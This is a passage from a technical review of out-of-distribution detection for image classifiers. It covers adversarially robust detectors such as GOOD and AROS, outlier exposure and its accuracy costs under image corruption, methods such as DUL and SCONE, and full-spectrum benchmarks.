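Most of the gain in detection comes from outside images when the test images are unaltered, and from adversarial training when they are attacked. ALOE combines the two methods with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but it protects less against larger perturbations. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained and tested it with a perturbation budget of 8/255, its AUROC with the MSP on CIFAR-10 was 84.3% on unaltered images and 28.7% when both the in-distribution and the novel images were attacked. They suggest that such training works only when the outside images closely resemble the novel test images.

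### GOOD: a guaranteed limit on confidence

Even if every known attack fails, a stronger one might succeed. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces GOOD, a training method that provides a mathematical guarantee. For a given novel image, it calculates an upper bound on the classifier's confidence that holds for every alteration within the limit.

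The calculation uses interval bounds. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2a − c, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and c between 0.1 and 0.3. Its largest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, and its smallest is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The ranges may be wider than necessary, but they include every value an attack could produce.

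At the last layer, the method calculates u_kl, the most by which the logit of class k could exceed that of class l. The classifier's confidence then can't exceed

max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, no class can have a probability above 1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein obtained a similar guarantee that no alteration within their size limit could make their classifier give a photo of a chimpanzee a probability of 22.7% or more for any CIFAR-10 class.

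GOOD trains the network to lower these bounds around outside images and to label unaltered familiar images as usual. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where only the novel images are altered, by at most about 2.5/255. ACET, an earlier method, trains against attacks on outside images but provides no guarantee.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under tested attacks | Guaranteed AUROC |
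|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, bounds on the easiest 80% | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, bounds on all outside images | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For GOOD with bounds on 80% of the outside images, it is between 42.3% and 48.2%. For ACET, it is between 0% and 74.5%.

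Applying the bounds to every outside image harms ordinary detection on CIFAR-10 because the outside collection still contains some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on those pictures also lowers confidence on the familiar images. House numbers are easier to separate from outside images, and on them GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 while keeping a clean accuracy of 96.3%.

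GOOD reduces accuracy much less than guaranteeing the labels of familiar images does. A comparable method that guarantees labels had a clean accuracy of only 71.2% on CIFAR-10, with a slightly smaller perturbation limit. A developer can therefore guarantee some protection for detection without making the classifier's labels robust.

### Newer defences

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD, which trains a separate network to distinguish in-distribution features from artificial and real out-of-distribution examples. In their CIFAR-10 tests, its AUROC was 94.3% on unaltered images and 69.3% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were adversarially altered by up to 8/255.

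Mirzaei and Mathis developed AROS, which needs no outside images. It starts with an adversarially trained classifier and samples improbable points in its feature space as stand-ins for novel images. A further layer learns to move slightly disturbed features back towards one of two stable points, one for familiar images and the other for novel ones. On the harder pair of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AROS had an AUROC of 88.2% on unaltered images and 80.1% under attack at 8/255, compared with 82.0% and 37.1% for ATD. For ImageNet against textures, AROS scored 78.3% on unaltered images and 69.2% under attack at 4/255.

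Mirzaei and Mathis also built AROS on a classifier without adversarial training. Across six pairs of datasets, adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack by 23 to 35 points but lowered it on unaltered images by 0.3 to 3.6 points. This is better evidence of a trade-off than comparisons between published networks, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

Robustness to attacks doesn't necessarily help a detector handle corrupted images. Mirzaei and Mathis applied the same corruption, such as blur or fog, to both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. Four earlier defences, including ALOE and ATD, had average AUROCs between 70.7% and 73.7%, about the same as detectors without such defences. Their own defence, AROS, reached 81.8%.

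*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that adjusts an existing classifier's score to avoid the heavy computation of retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes their median score. If the median is high and the copies' scores agree closely, ROSS raises it further, because novel images tend to have less stable scores. With novel images altered at 8/255, ROSS raised the MSP's AUROC from 3.8% to 52.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.7% to 37.5% on CIFAR-100. The attacks in these tests targeted the original score rather than the adjusted one, so the results may overstate ROSS's robustness. Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that adversarially trained defences may still do better against stronger attacks.

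*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses noise to certify that detection is robust to perturbations within an ℓ2 limit. The method works with any classifier and requires no special training.

Results without a guarantee need caution because researchers often find stronger attacks later. Croce and colleagues re-examined a classifier whose reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%. Its accuracy fell to 18.5% in their standard tests and to 7.4% in a simple additional test. The figures for AROS and ROSS could also fall under stronger attacks.

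### Robustness that does carry over

Adversarial robustness on ordinary test images does predict adversarial robustness under covariate shift. Li, Wang and colleagues assessed 706 networks, measuring accuracy under attack on standard images and on shifted images of the same classes. For most shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation. Averaged over corruptions of CIFAR-10, the line for networks trained with an ℓ∞ limit was

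accuracy under attack, corrupted = 0.79 × accuracy under attack, standard − 4.2 points

A network with 60% accuracy on standard images should get about 43% on corrupted ones. The relation between the two accuracies was weaker for noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A, and most of the networks that departed from it were among the best.

Adversarial training also made clean accuracy a better predictor of accuracy under most corruptions. For CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, clean accuracy explained almost none of the variation in accuracy among ordinary networks, but 84% of it among adversarially trained ones.

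Both sides of these comparisons measure whether the network keeps the correct class's logit highest under attack. A network that has learnt stable features for Shiba Inus can use them whether the photo is sharp or foggy. Detection instead depends on how the network scores unseen classes, such as foxes. Adversarial training on dogs doesn't supply images of foxes, since a change of 8/255 doesn't turn a photo of a dog into one of a fox. Li, Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude unseen classes from their benchmark, despite the "OOD" in its name.

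## Training for detection and for robustness together

ALOE and GOOD adapted outlier exposure to resist attacks, but most developers use the plain version because they only want to reject more novel objects. The plain version can make a classifier much less accurate on familiar objects in poor conditions.

### What outlier exposure does to the outputs

The loss has two terms:

E_familiar[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_outside[CE(f(x′), uniform)]

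The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output, which is lowest when every class gets the same probability. For the fox with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the second term is 2.40, while the minimum for three breeds is ln 3, or 1.10. Training on fox photos would therefore push the top probability down towards one third, where the MSP could reject the photos.

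The output with the lowest possible loss has a simple form. If an image occurs with density p_in among the familiar images and p_out among the outside ones, let q = p_in / (p_in + α p_out). The ideal output is then

q × (ordinary output) + (1 − q) / K

Suppose the ordinary output for a blurred dog is 0.90 for Shiba Inu, 0.06 for husky and 0.04 for beagle. With q = 0.5, the ideal output is about 0.62, 0.20 and 0.19, so the label is still right. With q = 0.01, it is 0.339, 0.331 and 0.330. Shiba Inu is still ahead, but a real network only approximates the ideal output and could easily get the order wrong. Blurred dogs are at risk of this error because the familiar training set contains hardly any of them, while a large collection of outside images may contain many blurred images.

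### The cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard training and another with outlier exposure, with α set to 0.5. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six sets of novel images, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outside photographs used in training. It lowered accuracy by more than 10% across corrupted CIFAR-10 images and two other image sets with the same classes, and it also lowered accuracy on clean images.

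Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) give more detailed figures in *The Best of Both Worlds*. They fine-tuned a larger CIFAR-10 network with two collections of outside images, ImageNet-RC (a shrunken copy of ImageNet) and TIN-597. The table gives the percentage of corrupted images that each network mislabelled.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC | Outlier exposure, TIN-597 |
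|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 42.4 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| Impulse noise | 44.1 | 70.9 | 56.5 |
| Frost | 18.0 | 31.8 | 24.6 |
| JPEG compression | 18.6 | 21.4 | 41.3 |
| Motion blur | 19.3 | 20.0 | 22.7 |
| Contrast | 18.2 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 30.0 |

The damage varies widely with the choice of outside images. Training with ImageNet-RC barely changes the error on JPEG-compressed pictures, but training with TIN-597 more than doubles it. On CIFAR-100, TIN-597 also raised the JPEG error, from 44.9% to 62.9%. A possible explanation is that the TIN-597 pictures carry traces of compression that CIFAR pictures lack. The network could then learn to give uncertain predictions for compressed pictures, whatever they show. Lee and Kang's detectors took a similar shortcut when they learnt to recognise a dataset.

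Like the outside images used for GOOD, ImageNet-RC includes pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs, frogs and trucks, which probably explains part of the drop in performance from using it.

With ImageNet-RC, accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise fell from 87.4% to 72.6%. Ordinary testing on clean images would have missed this drop, because accuracy there only went from 96.1% to 96.0%.

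### The sensitive-robust theorem

Zhang and colleagues argue that the conflict is built into the goal of detection, and they call it the "sensitive-robust dilemma". A detector should be sensitive to novel images and a classifier should be robust to shifted ones. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the average cross-entropy loss for shifted images of familiar classes:

loss on shifted images ≥ C − √2 · E_novel[√(L_out − ln K)] − 2d

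L_out is the outlier exposure term for a novel test image, and its minimum is ln K. As detection training succeeds, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lower bound rises.

The last term, d, is based on how much two networks of the same type disagree, measured as the average difference between their output probabilities. It is the largest amount, over all such pairs, by which disagreement on shifted images can exceed disagreement on novel ones. If d is small, two networks that agree on novel images must also nearly agree on shifted ones.

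The proof has three steps:

- A low L_out means that the outputs for novel images are close to uniform.
- If d is small, the outputs for shifted images must be close to uniform too.
- The correct answer for a shifted dog is a single breed, which is far from uniform, so an output close to uniform has a high loss.

The conclusion concerns loss, not accuracy. If every image has one certain label and the network type can output equal probabilities everywhere, C equals 1 − 2/K, or 0.8 for ten classes, which is the highest value the bound can reach. A network can have a loss of 0.8 and still label every image correctly, for example by giving each correct class a probability of 0.45 and each of the other nine about 0.06.

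The argument depends on the assumption that d is small. Zhang and colleagues defend it by pointing out that novel images can be anything, so some will closely resemble familiar or shifted ones, and these are the hardest to detect. But suppose some network of the given type does both jobs well, naming shifted dogs with near certainty and giving all classes equal probability for foxes. A network that gives all classes equal probability for every image agrees with it on foxes but differs by about 0.9 on shifted dogs, so d is at least about 0.9. The bound is then 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is uninformative because a loss can't be negative.

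The theorem therefore matters only when no network of the given type can do both jobs well, and it gives no reason to think that real networks are in that situation.

The analysis also doesn't directly cover every detector, and it doesn't apply at all to those with a separate output for novelty. For networks fine-tuned to give outside images a low energy score, Zhang and colleagues offer a less formal argument. The training pushes down each logit in proportion to its softmax probability, so the highest logit falls fastest and the output still flattens. With ImageNet-RC, this fine-tuning raised the average entropy of the predictions for shifted CIFAR-10 images from 0.11 to 1.05, out of a possible 2.30. With TIN-597, entropy rose only to 0.14, but accuracy on noisy images still fell by almost four points, so flattening can't fully explain the loss of accuracy.

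### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can give Shiba Inu a probability of 80% based on a lot of evidence or very little. Zhang and colleagues use this difference in their method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL). The network outputs a positive number a_k for each breed, roughly like a count of supporting cases, and the breed's probability is a_k divided by the sum of these numbers over all breeds.

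The counts 80, 10 and 10 give the same probabilities as 8, 1 and 1 (0.8, 0.1 and 0.1), but the larger counts are stronger evidence for them. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its differential entropy h measures how spread out it is, and is −4.2 for the larger counts and −2.6 for the smaller ones. A detector can use h to reject an image of a fox even if the network gives one breed a probability of 80%.

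An earlier method, the prior network, also outputs such counts, but it trains them to be equal for outside images, which flattens the prediction. DUL starts from a finished classifier and fine-tunes it with

E_familiar[CE] + E_outside[λ max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ KL(p ‖ p₀)]

Here h₀ and p₀ are the spread and the prediction for an outside image before fine-tuning, and h and p are the same quantities afterwards. The λ term rewards the network for increasing the spread by at least m, and the γ term penalises it for changing the prediction. If the network treats some blurred dog images like outside images, their spread may increase, but their predicted labels should stay the same.

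Each cell in the table gives accuracy on noisy familiar images, then FPR95 (lower is better). For ImageNet-200, the outside images come from ImageNet's other 800 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 87.4 / 42.0 | 87.4 / 42.0 | 74.8 / 58.2 |
| Ordinary, with energy score | 87.4 / 32.5 | 87.4 / 32.5 | 74.8 / 51.9 |
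| Outlier exposure | 72.6 / 6.6 | 80.5 / 11.6 | 74.8 / 53.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 79.0 / 3.6 | 83.7 / 19.4 | 73.3 / 59.7 |
| Prior network | 85.5 / 4.3 | 79.2 / 17.3 | 74.4 / 63.8 |
| DUL | 88.0 / 5.9 | 87.9 / 6.9 | 75.6 / 49.1 |

DUL gets most of the improvement in detection and stays as accurate on noisy images as ordinary training. It isn't designed to make the classifier more robust, and it doesn't noticeably do so. On CIFAR-10, its 0.6-point lead over ordinary training is about the size of the variation between runs.

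The ImageNet-200 column is quite different from the other two. Outlier exposure does no harm there, and it slightly lowers the average error over the 15 standard corruptions, from 57.9% to 57.1%. But it does little for detection, since a developer would get a lower FPR95 by switching to the energy score without retraining the network.

The novel test images for CIFAR-10 are house numbers, textures and scenes, which are easy to tell from animals and vehicles. The dilemma is supposed to come from novel images that look familiar, and these tests contain hardly any. The ImageNet-200 tests do include some, the hard SSB images, and DUL wrongly accepts 72% of them, compared with 33% of the iNaturalist photographs.

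### Learning from what users upload

The dog-breed site could also collect its outside images from its own uploads. These arrive free, and they contain the very conditions and objects that the classifier has to deal with. But they come without labels, so sharp dogs, blurred dogs and foxes are all mixed together. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, describe such a collection as

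P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_familiar + π_c P_shifted + π_s P_novel

Treating the whole mixture as outside images severely harms robustness. In one simulation, half of the mixture was CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and a tenth was images of house numbers. Outlier exposure on this mixture rejected almost all the house numbers, but accuracy on the noisy images fell to 37.6% because the network had been trained to be uncertain about them.

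Their method, SCONE, uses the energy score S(x) and rejects an image if the score is below zero. It trains the network to reject as many images in the mixture as possible, under two constraints:

- At most 5% of the labelled familiar images may have S(x) ≤ m.
- The classification loss on those images must stay below a fixed limit.

The margin m is new; an earlier method, WOODS, amounts to setting it to zero. With no margin, the rejection boundary can lie so close to the sharp images of dogs that blurred ones are rejected. A large margin pushes the sharp images' scores far above zero, which also raises the scores of blurred images with similar features.

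Bai and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes. Let g be the difference between the two logits, and suppose that g changes by at most L for each unit of distance in feature space. If every familiar image has the right label and a score above m, and every shifted image lies within δ of a familiar one of its class, the network accepts and correctly labels every shifted image whenever

m > ln 2 + Lδ/2

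With m = 3, g for a familiar image must be at least 4.6 in absolute value. If L = 4 and δ = 1, g for the shifted image differs by at most 4, so its sign and the label stay the same.

By the same reasoning, if a fox's features lie within δ of a Shiba Inu's, its score is also above zero and the site accepts it. The result therefore depends on which images the shifted ones lie close to. Bai and colleagues prove that robustness is achievable, assuming that shifted images lie close to familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues assume that they lie close to novel images and derive a conflict. A blurred dog may well lie close to both familiar and novel images.

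The results for house numbers show the effect of the margin. Clean accuracy is about 95% in every row.

| Training | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with energy score | 75.1 | 35.6 |
| Outlier exposure on the mixture | 37.6 | 0.8 |
| Margin 0 (WOODS) | 52.8 | 2.1 |
| Margin 2 | 58.5 | 3.2 |
| Margin 10 (SCONE) | 84.7 | 10.9 |
| Margin 20 | 84.6 | 19.0 |

With a margin of 10, SCONE beats the ordinary network on both measures, but it doesn't do so in every test. With one collection of scenes as the novel images, accuracy on noisy images rose by a similar amount, but FPR95 also rose, from 8.3% to 10.2%. On a hundred ImageNet classes, switching from WOODS to SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44.5% to 65.3%, but it also raised FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%.

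A developer has no labels for choosing the margin, so Bai and colleagues track the share of the mixture that the network rejects. That share fell from 55.5% at a margin of 2 to 17.3% at a margin of 10, roughly as expected if the network had stopped rejecting noisy familiar images. They choose the margin at which this drop occurs.

SCONE's training mixture contained the same kind of noise and the same source of novel images as the test, so the figures apply best to a site whose future uploads resemble its past ones. Zhang and colleagues ran SCONE without this advantage, using ImageNet-RC, no noisy images and a margin of only 1. Its accuracy on noisy images was 78.8%, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training. This was hardly a fair test of SCONE, because a margin of 1 had very little effect even in the original experiments.

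### Tight clusters in one layer, loose ones in another

DUL and SCONE change the network's outputs, while the method in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) changes its features. The method is based on the observation that neural collapse varies between layers. In a VGG17 network trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, layers with stronger collapse were better for detection and worse for what the paper calls "OOD generalization", with correlations of magnitude 0.77 and 0.60, respectively.

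"Generalization" here means transfer to new classes, which they test much as Chou and colleagues did, by training a new classifier on the frozen features. Transfer is a different ability from recognizing familiar classes in shifted images, such as a dog in a blurred photo, and the experiments don't measure accuracy on such images.

Both correlations have a plausible explanation. When all Shiba Inus have nearly the same features, they occupy a small region of feature space, and a fox is more likely to fall in the empty space between breeds. But the network has then discarded information about how Shiba Inus vary, such as in coat length or pose, which a classifier for new classes may need.

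Harun and colleagues therefore divide the work. The main body of the network, the encoder, supplies features for new classes, and an added term in its loss discourages collapse:

−(1/N) Σ log(distance from each image's features to its nearest neighbour's)

The sum runs over a batch of N images, with all features rescaled to length 1. If a class's features shrank to a single point, the distances would go to zero and the term would grow without limit. The projector consists of two further layers between the encoder and the classifier. Its weights are fixed from the start in a perfectly symmetrical pattern, which encourages collapse, and detection uses the projector's output.

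Each cell gives the error on new classes and then FPR95, averaged over eight datasets. Lower is better for both.

| Network | Ordinary training | Encoder | Projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.5 / 94.9 | 41.9 / 87.6 | 66.4 / 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4 / 97.4 | 47.7 / 86.2 | 63.1 / 69.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 52.7 / 90.2 | 52.6 / 90.9 | 63.5 / 83.2 |

Using the encoder for one task and the projector for the other gives better results on both than ordinary training does, and lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. The comparison makes the method look better than it is, though, because two of the ordinarily trained networks have an FPR95 no better than the 95% expected from random guessing.

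Collapse is also only part of the explanation. A one-layer projector produced slightly tighter clusters than a two-layer one, but its FPR95 was worse, at 87.4% compared with 65.1%. In the small vision transformer, the new method improved detection even though the clusters were looser than with ordinary training. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier add that collapse often appears on training images but not on test images, so it is a doubtful explanation of how a network handles new images.

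Harun and colleagues use label smoothing because it strengthens collapse, but among the 56 ResNet-50s that Krumpl and colleagues tested, recipes with softened labels were generally bad for detection.

Tight clusters may even hide some changes in the input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that networks trained on images from a single domain compress their features into the few directions that separate the classes, which makes distance and logit scores less sensitive to a change of domain. That would suit a site that wants to accept sketches of dogs, provided the classifier still labels them correctly, but not a hospital that wants a warning when its scanner changes.

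### Is the trade-off necessary?

Training can sometimes improve detection without reducing robustness. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the detection term and found that the trade-off was far from constant. With outlier exposure, a weight of 0.0005 cut FPR95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. Increasing the weight a thousandfold, to the usual 0.5, cut FPR95 by less than three more points and raised the error by another five. With energy fine-tuning, a very small weight lowered FPR95 from 20.6% to 14.7% with no loss of accuracy.

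A more telling experiment added the DUL term that holds predictions steady to the two older methods. Both recovered to about 87% accuracy on noisy images. Outlier exposure lost most of its detection benefit, with FPR95 rising from 6.6% to 29.6%, because the MSP can reject a fox only if the prediction for the fox is flat. Energy fine-tuning kept nearly all of its benefit, because the energy score can fall without any change in the prediction. Its FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 6.2%, and its clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

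Most of the trade-off therefore seems to come from using the same probabilities both to classify images and to detect novel ones. A separate signal for novelty removes the conflict in principle. The simplest is an extra class for "none of these", but it can miss novel objects that resemble a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

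Flattened outputs can't explain every conflict. Bai and colleagues also tested IRM and VREx, two methods meant to make a classifier rely on features that stay useful when conditions change. Neither trains the network to be uncertain. Both raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images by two or three points, but the resulting classifiers accepted more novel images than an ordinarily trained one in all three reported tests. When the novel images were house numbers, FPR95 rose from 35.6% to 63.7% with IRM and 55.9% with VREx, although AUROC hardly changed. Clean accuracy also fell by about four points with each method, so detection may have suffered because the classifier was weaker overall.

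Any loss function will leave some conflict between robustness and detection, because heavy fog or blur can make a Shiba Inu and a fox indistinguishable. A milder form of this limit may affect SCONE, since raising its margin from 10 to 20 made it accept more house numbers without handling any more noisy images correctly. But the drops of 10 or 15 points on CIFAR-10 are much larger than such overlap could plausibly explain, since DUL avoided them with the same network and the same outside images.

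## Tests that mix altered familiar images with novel ones

The usual detection test compares novel images with ordinary photos of familiar classes, so it doesn't measure how a detector handles altered images of those classes, such as a blurred dog. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed a test that includes them. A full-spectrum detector has to accept familiar classes both in ordinary photos and under covariate shift, and reject only novel classes.

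Suppose a detector's scores for sharp photos of dogs follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. Scores for foxes and blurred dogs are also normally distributed, with means of 7 and 7.5 and the same standard deviation. The AUROC for sharp dogs against foxes is 98%, and a threshold of 8.36 accepts 95% of the sharp dogs and only 9% of the foxes. It also rejects 80% of the blurred dogs, including many whose breed the classifier may have named correctly. Lowering the threshold to 5.86 would accept 95% of the blurred dogs, but also 87% of the foxes.

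The AUROC for blurred dogs against foxes is only 64%. If the test contains equal numbers of sharp and blurred dogs, the full-spectrum AUROC is 81%, the average of 98% and 64%.

Yang, Zhou and Liu built three such tests. In the first, a network learns handwritten digits and must also accept photographed house numbers, which many tests of CIFAR-10 classifiers use as novel images. In the second, a network learns CIFAR-10 and must also accept corrupted copies of its images and ImageNet photos of the same classes. In the third, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from a Spanish image bank. It must accept chest X-rays from two other sources, one of them a hospital in Hannover, and reject X-rays of hands, CT scans and everyday pictures. In the digit test, the energy score failed to separate familiar images from novel ones.

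Their own score, SEM, tries to cancel out appearance. It assumes that an image's features have one part for the object and an independent part for the style, so that

log p(object) = log p(all features) − log p(style)

The style term uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer. Suppose the log-probability of all the features is −18 for a sharp dog, −30 for a blurred dog and −28 for a fox, so the fox looks more familiar than the blurred dog. If the style terms are −8, −20 and −8, subtracting them leaves −10 for both dogs and −20 for the fox.

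SEM beat earlier scores on all three full-spectrum tests but did badly when Wang and colleagues ran it on standard tests. With six CIFAR-10 classes as familiar and the other four as novel, its AUROC was 40.2%, worse than chance, while the MLS reached 92.5%. A score built to tolerate changes of style can evidently become much less sensitive to new classes.

### How far detection falls on ImageNet

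Zhang and colleagues added a full-spectrum version to OpenOOD v1.5. It keeps the same novel images but adds 50,000 altered images to the 45,000 ordinary photographs that a detector must accept. The altered images are 10,000 from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its corruptions and severities, and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2. Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most detectors.

Because AUROC averages over pairs of images, the full-spectrum figure is a weighted average of two others:

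full-spectrum AUROC = (45/95) × AUROC for ordinary images + (50/95) × AUROC for altered images

Zhang and colleagues report the full-spectrum and ordinary figures, and the figures for altered images follow from the formula. The table shows near-OOD results in percent. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. MOS is a training method that sorts the classes into broader groups.

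| Method | Ordinary images | Full spectrum | Altered images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 50 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

The MSP is higher for an altered picture of a familiar class than for a picture of a novel class slightly less than half the time. The full-spectrum figure of 60.8% exceeds chance only because the test also includes unaltered photographs of familiar classes.

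The same calculation gives ResNet-50's accuracy on the altered images. The model labels 76.2% of the ordinary photographs correctly and 54.4% of all the familiar images in the full-spectrum test, so it labels only about 35% of the altered ones correctly. A detector that accepted every altered image, as this test requires, would accept wrong labels for about two-thirds of them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on ResNet-50s trained with different image alterations, so their results allow a direct comparison of robustness with detection. In the table, the figures for altered images come from the same calculation, and the AUROCs are for the MSP against near-OOD images. RandAugment applies random combinations of standard alterations, RegMixup adds Mixup's blended pictures to ordinary training, and StyleAugment repaints photographs in other styles.

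| Training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, altered | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 47.1 |
| RandAugment | 76.9 | 36.4 | 76.6 | 47.6 |
| RegMixup | 76.7 | 36.5 | 77.0 | 47.2 |
| StyleAugment | 74.7 | 38.1 | 75.8 | 49.8 |
| PixMix | 77.4 | 39.1 | 76.9 | 49.6 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 39.3 | 77.5 | 50.2 |
| DeepAugment | 76.8 | 40.8 | 76.7 | 51.7 |

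Networks that label altered images more accurately also separate those images better from novel ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Accuracy on altered images has a correlation of only 0.46 with AUROC on ordinary photographs. StyleAugment, the clearest case, has the lowest accuracy and AUROC on ordinary photographs but beats standard training on both measures on altered images.

This would be expected if robust training mainly raises the scores of blurred dogs and has little effect on those of sharp dogs and foxes. However, the comparison covers only seven networks, and the gains are small. Part of the gains must also come from higher accuracy, because the MSP tends to be low for misclassified images. If misclassified altered images lower AUROC as much as misclassified ordinary images did in the experiments with 56 ResNet-50s, DeepAugment's extra accuracy would account for about 1.4 of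 its 4.6 points.

Results for other scores are less consistent. Switching from standard training to AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% on near-OOD images but left it at 83% on far-OOD images. PixMix lowered GradNorm's full-spectrum AUROC on far-OOD images from 83.5% to 70.0%.

Using a large pretrained model may help more than training on altered images. Zhang and colleagues compared three classifiers built on vision transformers of the same size. A linear classifier on DINOv2's features did better than a network trained only on ImageNet in every detection test, including the full-spectrum ones. CLIP, used without further training, was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

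### Isolating the change of class

A full-spectrum test shows that detectors confuse altered images with novel ones, but it does not show whether appearance or class affects their scores more. The ImageNet-OOD test set helps to separate the two effects by keeping differences in appearance small. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky drew its images from the same database as the familiar classes.

They removed any class in the larger database that contained a familiar class or belonged to one. "Frozen dessert" was removed, for example, because ice cream is familiar. They also removed all living things, because the database's hierarchy is unreliable there. For example, it doesn't list cattle as herbivores. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person could tell apart from the familiar ones. This excluded violas, which look like violins, and Aqualungs, which appear in nearly every photo of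 a scuba diver. After another six hours of checking, 31,807 images remained.

The resulting test set is much cleaner than older ones, but it contains no foxes or other animals, so it can't test a classifier on the kind of novel image that the dog-breed site would receive most often.

In their main comparison, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each image's distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a network trained without labels on other pictures. They used this distance to split ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups, and did the same with the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. At similar distances, the energy score, ReAct and a third detector, ViM, flagged renditions of familiar classes more readily than photographs of novel ones.

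That result supports the claim that these detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, though the comparison depends on how one measures distance. A cartoon lighthouse and a photo of a fried egg can be equally far from ImageNet when measured with one network's features but not with another's.

A simpler test avoids the problem. It used a photo of an ostrich that the classifier labelled correctly with nearly 100% confidence. Zooming in left the label unchanged and lowered the confidence only to 98%. Before the zoom, the photo ranked above 99% of the novel images on every score. Afterwards, it still ranked above 95.3% of them on the MSP, but above only 83.7% on the energy score and 61.4% on ReAct. This is a single picture, chosen as an illustration.

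They also applied detectors to five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so a detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they consistently flagged blurred images as novel and accepted noisy ones. At least some of their response to corruption therefore does not depend on what a network has learnt.

The largest experiment used 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs, in percent, for separating four kinds of familiar image from ImageNet-OOD.

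| Score | Ordinary photos | Corrupted photos | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| MLS | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| ASH | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

Every detector gave a typical sketch of a familiar class a lower score than a typical photo of a novel one. The MSP, the oldest and simplest score, was the most robust to all three changes of appearance.

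Newer detectors also lost most of their advantage on ordinary photographs. On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, ASH beat the MSP by 5.5 points, but on ImageNet-OOD it was 0.3 points behind. Some of the progress on older benchmarks may therefore have come from detecting a different style of photograph.

### Noisy almonds

Industrial sorting gives researchers much tighter control over appearance. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed over 3.1 million small objects as they fell through a sorting machine, all against the same blue background. The 444 classes include varieties of wheat, damaged pasta, glass and cigarette butts. In one task, a network learns seven classes of almond product and must reject everything else.

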